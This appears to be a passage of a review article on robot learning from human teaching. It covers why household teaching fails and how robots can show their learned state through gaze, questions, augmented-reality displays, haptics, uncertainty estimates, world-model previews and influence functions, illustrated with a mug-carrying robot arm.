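| The teacher was tired or distracted | Corrections became rarer but mistakes did not | Count mistakes in runs that nobody interrupts |
| The arm did not detect the laptop | The route varies with the light or the camera's view | Look at what the arm has detected |
| A later lesson damaged the old one | The failure began after the arm learned a new task | Run the policy saved on Monday |

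The last check requires the robot to keep its old policies, and the check for other teachers requires it to record its lessons. Without old policies or lesson records, an owner has little evidence except the failure itself, and may respond by repeating Monday's lesson.

Changing scenes are the best-studied cause of failure, but mostly in simulations and laboratories. In Bahety and colleagues' kitchen simulations, for example, retraining a network on corrections helped only in the original scene. Teachers have trouble recognizing this cause because the lesson still works where they taught it. A robot arm's owner may decide that it is unreliable when it is responding consistently to something they haven't noticed, such as the angle of a laptop's lid.

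Some field evidence comes from factories. Siemens, for example, suspected that the failures it staged did not match the ones its packaging robot had in real use. The operators could control their workplace, so surprises are likely to be more common in a household.

When several people teach one robot, they can undo each other's lessons without knowing it. Suppose the owner's corrections have brought the laptop weight to −0.2, so the arm takes the detour. Their partner, who is in a hurry, pushes the arm back towards the straight route, which raises the weight to −0.1, and the arm crosses the laptop again. The owner corrects it that evening, and the arm alternates between routes for as long as both keep teaching. To each of them, the robot seems to learn quickly and forget by the next day. More lessons would not help, because the two want different things. They need to agree on a rule or give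 the arm separate settings.

The evidence for this problem is indirect, because the students who taught Fetch disagreed widely about names but each had a robot to themselves. A family sharing one robot could confuse it by calling the same object a "cup" and a "mug", even if they agreed on their preferences.

Some field evidence supports tiredness and distraction as reasons why teaching fails. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied how people who were not teaching a robot reacted to its errors outside the laboratory. They reacted to almost every error, and for 58% of the errors they volunteered information that could help explain what had gone wrong. The robot made more than one error in 13 interactions. People disengaged in 6 of these, for example by looking at their phones or walking away, and physically stepped in to help in 9. Some interactions included both.

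Either reaction could mislead a learning program. A program that treats silence as approval would count a person who had walked away as satisfied. If the owner saves a mug by moving the laptop out of the way, a program that records only outcomes may credit the arm with a success.

Ten people taught Ramaraj and colleagues' wall-builder remotely during the pandemic, and some sessions had delays and interruptions at home. All ten finished the task, but they were teaching a researcher, who could wait, understand what had happened and move objects for them when the connection was slow. A robot that learns from timing might instead treat a pause to answer the door as feedback on its behaviour.

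Sensing errors can make a successful lesson look like a failure. An arm that has learned to avoid laptops will still cross one it mistakes for a dark tray. If the owner responds with another correction, the program may increase a weight that was already right, and the arm will take needlessly long detours around the laptops it does recognize. The poor camera views at Siemens are field evidence that sensing can be the weak point.

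People can make the opposite mistake and blame the robot's eyesight for a problem with its learning. RiddleBot had no camera and applied fixed rules to tokens in a computer game. Even so, when Richter and colleagues asked teachers whether it had "visual limitations", the average answers in the three groups were between 3.6 and 3.8 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. Fetch's teachers could see which objects the robot had detected, because their tablet showed the camera picture with a box around each one. If an object had no box, the teacher could move it before starting a lesson.

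The evidence described here on skills lost during later lessons comes from laboratories. A lost skill goes unnoticed until somebody needs it or tests for it, and teachers may not test for it. Many of the students with the forgetful program tested it mainly on new objects in later sessions, so it appeared about as accurate as the program that kept summaries. Some also accidentally protected it from forgetting by reteaching the same word, because they called a green cup, a red cup and a mug all "cup" in different sessions.

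Suppose a robot recognizes 60% of the objects from its latest lesson but only 10% of the older ones. An owner who tests it on four new objects and one old one will see it succeed half the time, on average. With all five new objects and 20 old ones, the average would fall to a fifth.

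## Showing the teacher what the robot has learned so far

Owners who don't know which tests to run could still learn a lot if the robot showed its state. The learning program already calculates which action it rates highest, and sometimes how certain that rating is. A policy summary describes the policy between lessons, and the robot can also show its state during a lesson through its gaze, questions, a display or touch.

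### Looking at the expected answer

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), each demonstration also tests what the robot has learned. When the teacher picks up an object to sort, the program predicts which bin the teacher will choose, and the robot looks at that bin, turning its head faster when the prediction is more confident. The teacher then puts the object in the correct bin and can see whether the robot was right. If the mug arm had a head, it could show its predicted path by looking straight across the laptop just before the owner guided it around.

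The researchers first tried the idea online, with 87 people and an on-screen character that moved to the bin it predicted. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The effect of the feedback depended on the learner's starting point:

- Some learners began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. Feedback led people to give them more outer-ring examples, and these learners sorted better.
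- Some began with no bias. Feedback did not improve their sorting, but people judged their understanding more accurately.
- Some could not take shape into account, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. Feedback led people to give them more examples, and their sorting got worse, but people had a much better idea of how little they had learned about that rule.

The last result matters to an owner whose arm has no feature for laptops, because learning that the feature is missing would spare them many useless lessons. But everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

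The researchers then tested gaze on a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, with a biased learner and 17 students, who were not told what the gaze meant. Nine students worked out that it showed the robot's prediction. With gaze, these students chose better examples and the robot learned more. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to acknowledge the lesson, and they did not show this improvement. Hardly anyone noticed the changes in head speed. A short explanation might have helped, but the study did not test one.

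Gaze is also easy to fake, as in the scripted robots that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, so a designer has to make sure the learned policy controls where the robot looks.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

When a robot asks a person to choose between two paths, the question also gives the person clues about what the robot has learned. If the paths differ in height, the person may assume that the robot is unsure about height. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that a robot that chooses its questions only to get informative answers may vary features it has already learned about, which makes it seem more confused than it is.

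Their program compares each question with what the robot has learned. It calculates the average and the spread of each feature across the paths in the question, and assumes that

P(question, given what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−|(μ, σ) in the question − (μ, σ) learned|²)

Here μ stands for the averages and σ for the spreads (standard deviations). Suppose the mug arm has learned to stay at a distance of 1 from the laptop, on a scale from 0 to 1, but is unsure how high to carry the mug. Its learned height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3.

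| Question | First path (distance, height) | Second path | Squared difference | What the owner would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features vary | 1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.125 | The arm is unsure about both |
| Only height varies | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.8 | 0 | The arm is unsure about height |

The second question exactly matches what the arm has learned, and the arm still learns from the answer which height the owner prefers. But another question could show the owner that the arm is unsure about height without teaching the arm anything. This happens if one path starts low and ends high while the other does the reverse, because both paths have the same average height.

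The program therefore maximizes

information gain + λ × (the person's estimated belief in what the robot has really learned)

When λ is 0, the robot chooses questions only for their information gain. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ at 1. They prove that if the person answers consistently, the information gain shrinks towards zero, so the robot gradually moves from questions that help it learn to questions that show what it has learned.

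In an online study, 50 people watched questions from a robot arm and rated how well it understood three preferences. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about. In a second study, another 50 people understood questions about two uncertain preferences as well as they understood questions about one. Both studies used only questions the program had chosen to be revealing, so they don't show how badly ordinary questions mislead people.

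Habibian and colleagues report that, in simulations and in-person studies, the robot learned as quickly from the combined questions as from purely informative ones, and the combined questions also kept people informed about what it had learned. The simulations are weaker evidence that people stayed informed, because the simulated people interpreted questions with the same formula the program used to choose them.

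### Waypoints and touch

A display can show the robot's plans more directly. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program infers which of several known goals they have in mind. An augmented-reality headset overlays a path to each goal on the person's view of the room. Each path is a line of waypoints, the positions the robot's hand would pass through. A path turns from grey to bright orange as its goal becomes more likely and disappears if the program rules that goal out, so the teacher can see the alternatives as well as the currently most likely goal.

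This helps only while the teacher is looking. Mullen and colleagues added a wristband that squeezes and vibrates when the robot needs guidance. The program decides when to use it by calculating how much the robot's next action could cost:

C = sum over goals of P(goal) × [value of the best action for that goal − value of the robot's planned action]

Suppose the mug arm assigns equal probability to the owner wanting it to pass left or right of the laptop, and plans to go straight ahead as a compromise. If going straight is 2 points worse than the best action for either goal, C is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the arm assigns 90% probability to left and goes left, it loses nothing if the owner wants left and perhaps 4 points if the owner wants right, so C is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the wristband would alert the owner only in the first case. It can also suggest what to do, for example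 by vibrating on the left and right to signal a sideways movement.

Touch feedback can come from the robot itself. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021) describes a soft display wrapped around a robot arm, which let people guiding the arm by hand feel how uncertain the robot was. This helped them find where the robot needed more training and give better demonstrations. A later version, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022), found that touch feedback shortened teaching and improved demonstrations compared with visual feedback, although the benefit depended on where the display sat on the arm. But an owner who feels a squeeze halfway across the desk still can't tell whether the arm is unsure about the laptop, the height of the mug or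 something else.

### Measuring doubt through disagreement

Mullen and colleagues' program assigns a probability to each goal, so its uncertainty is easy to calculate. A neural network that outputs only an action gives no measure of its uncertainty. One way to estimate it is to train several copies of the network on the same data, each starting from different random weights, and compare their actions. Training pushes the copies towards the same action in scenes that the data covers well. In other scenes their actions may differ, because nothing in the data has corrected the differences they started with.

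Suppose the mug arm has five copies of its policy. Each outputs how many centimetres to the left of a straight line the mug should pass, with negative numbers for the right. The program reports uncertainty if the standard deviation of the five outputs is above 5 cm.

| Scene | The five answers | Average | Standard deviation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop where the owner taught | 30, 31, 29, 30, 30 | 30 | 0.6 | Sure |
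| Laptop in a new place | 28, −31, 30, −29, 27 | 5 | 28.6 | Unsure |
| Laptop with its lid closed | 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Sure |

In the second scene, every copy would go around the laptop, but their average path passes over it. A display that showed the average without the uncertainty would mislead the teacher.

The third scene is more dangerous. Suppose the owner taught the arm only with open laptops, so all five copies learned to avoid lit screens. They all agree, wrongly, on carrying coffee over the closed laptop. The copies share the same examples, cameras and training method, and any of these can lead them all to the same mistake. Their agreement shows only that training led them to the same answer. Adding more copies would not help, because they would not have seen a closed laptop in training either.

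Disagreement can still be a useful warning, as it was in Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation.

### The chair-assembly study

In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues used this measure in an experiment with 12 people, eight of whom had interacted with a robot before. The participants taught a robot arm to pick up wooden chair legs and insert them into a base. The researchers had given the arm a few expert examples, but not enough for it to complete the task. Participants corrected it using Kelly and colleagues' human-gated method.

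Each person taught the arm in three conditions, in varying order, and the researchers reset its learning each time:

- With motion only, people had to work out what the arm had learned by watching it.
- With the screen, a monitor showed a simulated arm and coloured spheres at its learned waypoints. A sphere was green if the copies agreed and red if they did not.
- With the headset and wristband, people saw the same waypoints overlaid on the real workspace. The wristband inflated and squeezed when the arm approached a waypoint it was unsure about.

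When people saw only the arm's motion, they misread which leg it was working on in 35% of trials. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leftmost leg, and the participant "corrected" it by moving it to the rightmost. The correction taught the arm about a step it was not attempting. With either display, nobody made this mistake.

After the corrections, the robot also moved significantly closer to the actual positions of the chair parts with either display than with motion only. The error was smallest with the headset and wristband.

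Participants preferred both displays to motion alone and found them clearer and easier to interpret. Only the screen significantly improved their trust and their ratings of how well the robot learned. It was also the most popular condition, even though the headset and wristband gave better results. Several people said the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

The drop from 35% to zero is less surprising than it looks, because the displays marked where the arm was heading and people could read its destination directly. This made their corrections more relevant, but it doesn't show that they understood the policy. With only 12 people from one university community, the study also can't establish how often householders would misread a robot.

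Some of the difference in error may have come from the policy instead of the display. The two display conditions used the average of several copies of the policy, while the motion-only condition appears to have used a single copy, and averaging often reduces a network's errors. Averaging can't explain why the headset and wristband outperformed the screen, since both display conditions used it.

The study also measured what people understood about the arm's present subtask, not what they expected it to do later. The mug arm's owner would learn from a sphere beside the laptop that this mug will go around the laptop, but not what the arm will do tomorrow when there is a phone on the desk.

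### Which feedback leads to better demonstrations

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, compared several kinds of feedback by their effect on teaching. Their main measure was

teaching efficiency = share of test cases the robot can handle / number of demonstrations

A robot that can handle 90% of cases after six demonstrations therefore gives its teacher a score of 15%.

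In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics taught a small arm to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting area. In one condition, they received no feedback. In another, a picture after each demonstration showed the robot's planned paths from 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red. Median efficiency was 7.6% without the picture and 13.4% with it. This is about 1.8 times as high, an improvement of about 80%, though Sena and Howard report it as 180%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

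A picture of every possible path is impractical for more complicated tasks, so the second experiment used physical test runs. Thirty-six people from a plant nursery taught an arm to pick plants from a tray with 100 positions, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes each. One group saw no test runs while teaching. A second saw the robot repeat the last demonstration, a third saw it try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration, and a fourth chose their own tests.

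| Feedback | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that taught little or nothing | Positions the robot still could not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

Only the fixed tests significantly improved efficiency. Watching the robot repeat a demonstration shows whether it can copy that example, but not whether it can handle other positions. The repeat did help people notice their mistakes. Nobody who saw it demonstrated the wrong plant, while each of the other groups made three or four such errors. People who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw none, so giving an owner a "test" button may not be enough.

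If the counts in the last column cover all 27 sessions in each group, though, robots taught with the fixed tests failed on about 31% of positions, compared with 18% for robots taught without feedback. The fixed tests made each demonstration more useful but left less time for demonstrations. Each test run took about 25 seconds, so a round of five took more than two minutes, and a 15-minute session had room for at most seven rounds. Sena and Howard suggest that people may also have stopped too early. The tests would help an owner more if the robot could run them unattended.

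### Training the teacher

Another approach is to train people to give better demonstrations before the lesson. Machine teaching is the mathematics of choosing examples for a known learning program. It looks for the set of demonstrations that minimizes

|θ learned from the demonstrations − θ wanted|

while keeping the number of demonstrations below a limit. Here θ stands for the numbers that define the robot's skill. The calculation requires the desired skill as an input, and with a new household task only the owner knows what that is. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, therefore used it for practice tasks with known answers.

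One experiment used a simulated arm and the other a physical arm, with 32 novices in each. The program chose a position, and the participant showed how the arm should move from there. During eight practice rounds, half the participants saw an arrow showing the correct movement beside their own. The others practised without the arrow, and most of them adjusted the direction of their movements but not the size.

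The paper's headline improvement of 78.83% is an average over the last practice rounds of the two experiments, when the arrows were still visible. In simulation, the robot's error fell by 69% with the arrows on, and was still 51% below its starting level after the researchers removed them. Without arrows, on a skill people had not practised, the error fell by 50% in simulation and 77% on the physical arm. Practice therefore improved people's teaching, at least in tests held soon afterwards.

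Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tested whether such a skill lasts. They first used simulation to find which demonstrations suited their learning program. All the demonstrations completed the task, but only some produced a good policy. When paths, grips and timing were consistent across demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of grasping trials and 62.5% of insertion trials. When any one of the three varied, it succeeded in at most 12.5%.

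They then trained ten novices to demonstrate consistently, using an augmented-reality headset that showed a tube to stay inside, the correct gripper angle and a speed bar. Ten others gave the same number of practice demonstrations, 90, without these cues. A third group of ten received live warnings about speed, collisions and movements the robot could not make, both in practice and in the later tests. The first two groups had no help in the tests. Everyone gave 30 demonstrations for each new policy, except in the obstacle task, where they gave 30 for each of the two routes.

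| Robot's success | Trained teachers | Practice without cues | Live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism (the practice task) | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Lift a cube | 91% | 25% | 27% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Grasp past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% | not tested |
| Grasp five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% | not tested |

Before training, success rates were between 14% and 22% in the first two groups. In the task with two objects, every trained teacher's robot did better than every untrained teacher's. The effects were large, even for such small groups, and at the follow-up people had kept much of the skill without a refresher.

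The comparison with live warnings doesn't show that training beats live feedback in general, because the warnings weren't about consistency. Consistency was also the right lesson for one learning program, but another might need different habits. Identical demonstrations can leave a robot unprepared for its own mistakes, as happened with the early kart-racing policy.

Live feedback can still help with the movement itself. In *RUMI* (2026), five people with little experience of steering robots recorded demonstrations while augmented reality showed a virtual robot following them. They moved more slowly when they could see the virtual robot, apparently to let it catch up.

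Training and displays solve different problems. A trained owner can give clear demonstrations of the detour and still not know whether the arm has learned to avoid closed laptops. Sun and colleagues measured how well the robots performed, but not whether the teachers could predict what the robots would do. Displays need the owner's attention during every lesson, whereas most of the training is done beforehand.

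### The cost in attention

Mullen and colleagues measured how much attention their displays required. Ten people taught a robot arm while playing a game on a screen at a right angle to the arm, so they couldn't watch both at once. The researchers compared a computer display, the headset alone, the wristband alone, and the two together.

People scored significantly higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband, because they could look away until it alerted them. With both the headset and the wristband, they also spent the least time steering the robot and had the highest teaching efficiency, measured as the robot's final confidence in the correct goal divided by the time spent steering. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the computer display. Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with a wristband, which they have not tested, might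 work about as well and would avoid the discomfort of the headset.

The position of a screen matters too. One participant in the chair study found the monitor distracting "because I had to take my eyes off of the robot".

Alerts save attention by telling people when they can safely look away, so their reliability depends on how well the robot measures its own uncertainty. If all five copies of the mug arm's policy agree on crossing a closed laptop, the wristband won't squeeze, and an owner who has learned to rely on it may be looking elsewhere when the coffee spills.

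## Forecasting what the robot will do after a lesson

A display that draws what the current policy will do in the next second or two can show an owner that a robot arm carrying a mug is about to cross the laptop, in time for the owner to step in. It doesn't show what a correction would change. To forecast the effects of a lesson, an interface would need to show what the updated policy would do in other scenes, such as on another desk tomorrow.

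### Previewing the next second or two

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had people teach a simulated car while dots on the screen marked its predicted positions over the next ten steps, or one second. The person took over if the dots led to a crash. The program placed the dots by assuming that the car would repeat its current action for the whole second. With the mug arm, such dots could pass over the laptop even if the policy was about to turn the arm aside, so the owner might stop a run that needed no help.

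The program also trains on the predicted positions. When the person takes over, it records that their action was better than the car's, both at the current position and at the next few predicted ones, so one takeover teaches the car about places it has not reached yet. Looking too far ahead does harm, because the person's current action may be wrong a second later. Looking four steps ahead worked best for driving.

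Five students with driving licences taught the car. After 10,000 training steps, it succeeded in 76% of test drives, and the students had steered for 2,900 steps. The next-best method reached 46% and required 4,900 steps of steering. When a neural network replaced the human teacher and took over according to the predicted path, removing the preferences from training cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the program used each takeover, and the comparison with the next-best method doesn't show how much the dots helped.

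Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, applied previews to a physical robot arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the planned paths of the two gripper tips over the real workspace. The paths cover the next 1.5 seconds and are redrawn twice a second. They come from the policy's own planned actions, so they show planned turns. The policy keeps planning while the operator steers, which lets the operator see when it is safe to hand back control. But the policy's weights stay fixed until the session ends, so the previews don't show what it has yet to learn from the operator's corrections.

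The researchers tested previews with two training methods. The program either copied the corrections or learned to prefer each correction to the movement the policy had planned. The table averages their reported success rates across four tasks, with 25 runs of each.

| Training | Corrections without previews | Corrections with previews | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
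| Prefer corrections to the plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Previews helped a lot with preference training but made little difference to copying. The mixture gave copying its best result and preference training its worst, which is hard to explain. Each policy learned from only five recorded sessions per task, so chance variation in the recordings may be part of the reason.

Previews had a clearer effect on unnecessary recovery movements, which a robot makes when nothing has gone wrong. Policies trained on corrections made without previews produced 214 of these movements in 120 successful runs. With previews, the number fell to 21. When an operator steps in before a mistake, the recorded correction includes less backing away from mistakes, so the robot has less of it to copy.

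### A preview that follows the teaching

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the policy while the person is still teaching. The person holds a phone attached to a gripper like the robot's, and no robot needs to be present. The phone sends its camera image to a server, which runs the policy and returns the next 16 planned gripper positions. The phone shows these positions as a trail of virtual coins in the real scene.

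If the trail looks wrong, the person demonstrates the right movement with the handheld gripper. The server retrains the policy on a mix of old demonstrations and new corrections, and the coins show the updated plan within minutes.

| System | What the person sees | How far ahead | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Dots on a screen | 1 s, repeating one action | During the session |
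| Jiang and colleagues | Gripper paths in a headset | 1.5 s | After the session |
| Fang and colleagues | Coins on a phone | 16 planned positions | Within minutes |

On a block-sorting task, 50 corrections collected with the phone gave a score of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for corrections collected while a real robot ran its policy. Each phone correction took 56 seconds on average, compared with 92 on the real robot. On a towel-folding task, corrections that an expert chose after watching videos of the robot's failures lowered the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.50. Corrections collected with the updating preview led to a score of 0.88.

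The coins show only the scene in front of the phone, but a lesson can also change what the robot does elsewhere. When Fang and colleagues added 12 corrections from one room, the policy's score there rose from 0.52 to 0.81, and its average score in three other rooms rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Someone watching the coins in the first room would not have seen the improvement in the others. An owner could carry the phone to another desk and look, but they would have to remember what the old policy did there.

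A drawn path also leaves out force and friction, so the coins could show the gripper reaching the mug correctly without showing that the mug will slip.

### Trying the lesson on a copy

To forecast the effects of a lesson in other scenes, an interface could try it on a copy of the policy:

1. Save the present policy and make a trial copy.
2. Apply the teaching signal to the copy, exactly as a real update would.
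3. Run the old policy and the copy from the same starting positions in a set of chosen scenes.
4. Show the person where the outcomes differ, and where they don't.

The arm itself keeps the old policy until the owner decides whether to accept the change.

Suppose the owner's correction would change the laptop weight from 0 to −0.5, as in the first example. The program plans a route on each of four desks, once with the old weights and once with the new ones.

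| Desk | Extra length of the detour | Time above a laptop | Old policy | Trial copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's desk | 0.3 m | 2 s | Across | Around |
| A crowded desk | 1.2 m | 2 s | Across | Across |
| A desk with a broken laptop | 0.6 m | 2 s | Across | Around |
| An empty desk | 0.3 m | 0 s | Across | Across |

The preview shows the owner that the lesson will fail on the crowded desk and cause a needless detour around the broken laptop. They could not have learned either fact by watching the corrected arm at their own desk.

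Forecasting what the robot will do after a lesson takes a fraction of a second when the reward function is explicit and the routes are known. With a neural network, the network first has to be trained on the lesson, and the forecast then needs the camera images that each copy of the network would receive as it moves the robot.

### Where to run the two copies

The copies can run in a physics simulator, in a learned world model or on the real robot. A physics simulator calculates movement from programmed shapes, masses and forces. A world model has learned from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions, often as video. Starting from a picture of the scene, the policy proposes a short movement, the world model generates video of the result, and the policy uses the latest images to choose its next movement.

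| Where the copies run | Fidelity | Time | Physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Good for rigid objects that somebody has modelled, poor for cloth and liquids | Fast runs, but matching a real scene can take months | None |
| World model | Realistic pictures, but objects may appear or behave wrongly | No scene to build, but the model must generate every video | None |
| Real robot | The real thing, though people cannot reset a scene exactly | Minutes per run | Spills, damage or injury |

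*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real runs, or 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, running an old and a new mug-carrying policy once on each of 20 desks would take 96 minutes of human work. A simulator could quickly show whether the mug's route passes over the laptop, but simulators model liquids such as coffee badly.

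World models make it easy to test robot policies in new scenes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to add objects to photographs of a robot's workspace, then ran policies in video generated from the edited pictures. An owner could use the same method to add a phone to a photograph of a desk and run the robot's policy in the generated video.

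The researchers also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, a robot told to close a laptop did so with a pair of scissors still lying on it. When they set up the scene with real props, the robot did the same thing. Finding such a mistake in video first lets people prepare for it or skip the physical test.

### How well world models predict real performance

Choromanski and colleagues checked their predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a policy. The world model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks. For one version, it also correctly predicted that new objects to handle would reduce success more than new backgrounds, and new backgrounds more than distracting toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this figure is imprecise because it comes from only four kinds of change. The predicted success rates were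 lower than the real ones.

Other studies let a policy respond to the generated video, as a preview would have to. *PlayWorld* (2026), *ViTacWorld* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) compared the results with real robots, and *RoboScape* (2025) compared them with a physics simulator. Another set of studies gave the world model a complete list of actions and used it only to predict their effects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) checked these predictions against real robots, and *DreamTrue* (2026) checked them against a simulator.

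| Source | What differed between the policies | Source of the actions | Checked against | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Design, training data and task | Policy reacting to the video | Real robot | 0.88 |
| *ViTacWorld* | Three stages of training, four tasks | Policy reacting to the video | Real robot | 0.86 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three designs, four tasks | Policy reacting to the video | Real robot | 0.89 (average over tasks) |
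| *RoboScape* | Stages of training | Policy reacting to the video | Simulator | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six separate policies | Given in advance | Real robot | 0.98 |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | Seven separate policies | Given in advance | Real robot | 0.61 |
| *DreamTrue* | Four policies, three tasks | Given in advance | Simulator | 0.94 (by rank) |

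The highest figure, 0.98, is less relevant to a teacher than it looks, because a newly taught copy has never run and no list of its actions exists. The copy has to choose its actions from the generated video, where one bad frame can lead to a bad action. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *FutureWorlds* that errors build up because the model predicts each new frame partly from its own earlier ones. Choromanski and colleagues used eight-second videos and describe consistent videos of a minute or more as a future goal.

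A world model's predictions can also correlate highly with real success rates and still be far off. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real runs, and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 20 percentage points, and the model predicts a gap of 20 points between the worst and best policies when the real gap is 60.

World models tend to overestimate how often a robot will succeed. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two models overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy, which made the differences between versions look smaller. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were. One cause is training on successful demonstrations, from which a model learns little about failure. The baseline model in *DreamTrue*, for example, sometimes showed a robot finishing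 its task after it had failed to grasp the object. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

An owner comparing a policy before and after one lesson is looking for a small difference. *ViTacWorld* made a similar comparison, between versions of the same policy after successive rounds of training, and its average error was 12.3 points. If a lesson raised success by 10 points, errors of that size could hide the improvement, unless the model misjudged both versions by about the same amount.

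A model's average can be accurate even when some of its videos show the wrong outcome. The model in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* had an average error of only 4.8 points, but it reproduced just a third of the real successes. Judging from the published percentages, the robots succeeded in 9 of 105 runs. The model's videos showed 10 successes, which is close to the real total, but 7 of those 10 never happened.

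Ma and colleagues compared seven video models and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than short-term realism, so judging a model by how realistic its videos look won't solve this problem. Most of these studies scored only whether the task succeeded. The arm carrying the mug delivers the coffee whether it crosses the laptop or goes around it, so its owner would need a model that also predicts the route correctly.

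### Tracing behaviour back to a lesson

Suppose the arm passes too close to the laptop after dozens of demonstrations, and the owner wants to know which of them caused this. The direct method is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy, see what changes, and repeat for each of the others. With 100 demonstrations, this takes 100 rounds of training.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. For a training example z and some measure f of the robot's behaviour, the influence is

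Ψ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the error on that example changes with the policy's weights, and ∇f describes how the behaviour f changes with them. H measures how sharply the training error curves around the current weights, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. Together, these terms estimate how f would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

In a simple example, a policy has one weight, the distance in centimetres between the mug and the laptop. Training minimizes the average squared error over four demonstrations, at 30, 30, 30 and 10, which sets the weight to 25. For the demonstration at 10, ∇ℓ is 2 × (25 − 10) = 30, H is 2 and ∇f is 1, so the influence is −15. Dividing by −4, because there are four demonstrations, gives the estimated effect of removing it, an increase of 3.75 cm. Retraining without it would increase the distance by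 5 cm, to 30. The estimate is 25% too small, but it correctly identifies the demonstration that brought the mug closer. In this example, the error would shrink to 1% with 100 demonstrations.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole runs. It scores each test run +1 for success or −1 for failure, then estimates how much each demonstration encouraged the actions in that run. A demonstration that mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative total.

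In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. It should have pulled upwards when another book lay on top, but it often pulled sideways and the top book fell. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls had usually appeared with a white background, like the one in the test. The method identified these white-background sideways pulls as harmful. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations accordingly and retrained the policy, its success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

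An interface could present this kind of result as a short list of clips. After the arm carried coffee over the keyboard, the interface might play the two demonstrations that had most encouraged that route, and the owner might notice that both showed a closed laptop. Agia and colleagues also estimate a new demonstration's effect before training on it. The interface could turn that estimate into a quick forecast, such as "this lesson will probably make the detour more likely on the crowded desk". However, their method adds up the effects of demonstrations as if they were independent, and *TUCO* (2026) describes influence as a local estimate, based on a small change in one example's weight, so the sum could miss some effects of a large batch of lessons.

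Agia and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy, and they also needed 25 test runs on the real robot. For a policy with billions of weights, *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computing time from 8,055 hours on a graphics processor to 26. That is practical for a company cleaning up its data, but an owner who wants to know what just went wrong would still wait more than a day with one processor.

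Demonstrations that look good to a teacher may still train a robot poorly. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, training on the two-thirds of demonstrations that their method selected raised average success from 60% to 68%. Training on the same number selected by an expert-defined measure of quality lowered it to 47%.

### What people have tried

Human teachers have used some of these forecasts, but researchers have mostly measured the robot's performance instead of the teacher's understanding.

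| Forecast | Who used it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The next second or two | Students with a simulated car, and operators of a real arm | How well the robot learned |
| The next movement after an update | Four users in different rooms, and ten other volunteers | The robot's scores for the four, and opinions for the ten |
| Policies running in a world model | No teachers | Agreement with real or simulated success |
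| The influence of each demonstration | No teachers | The robot's success after choosing data |

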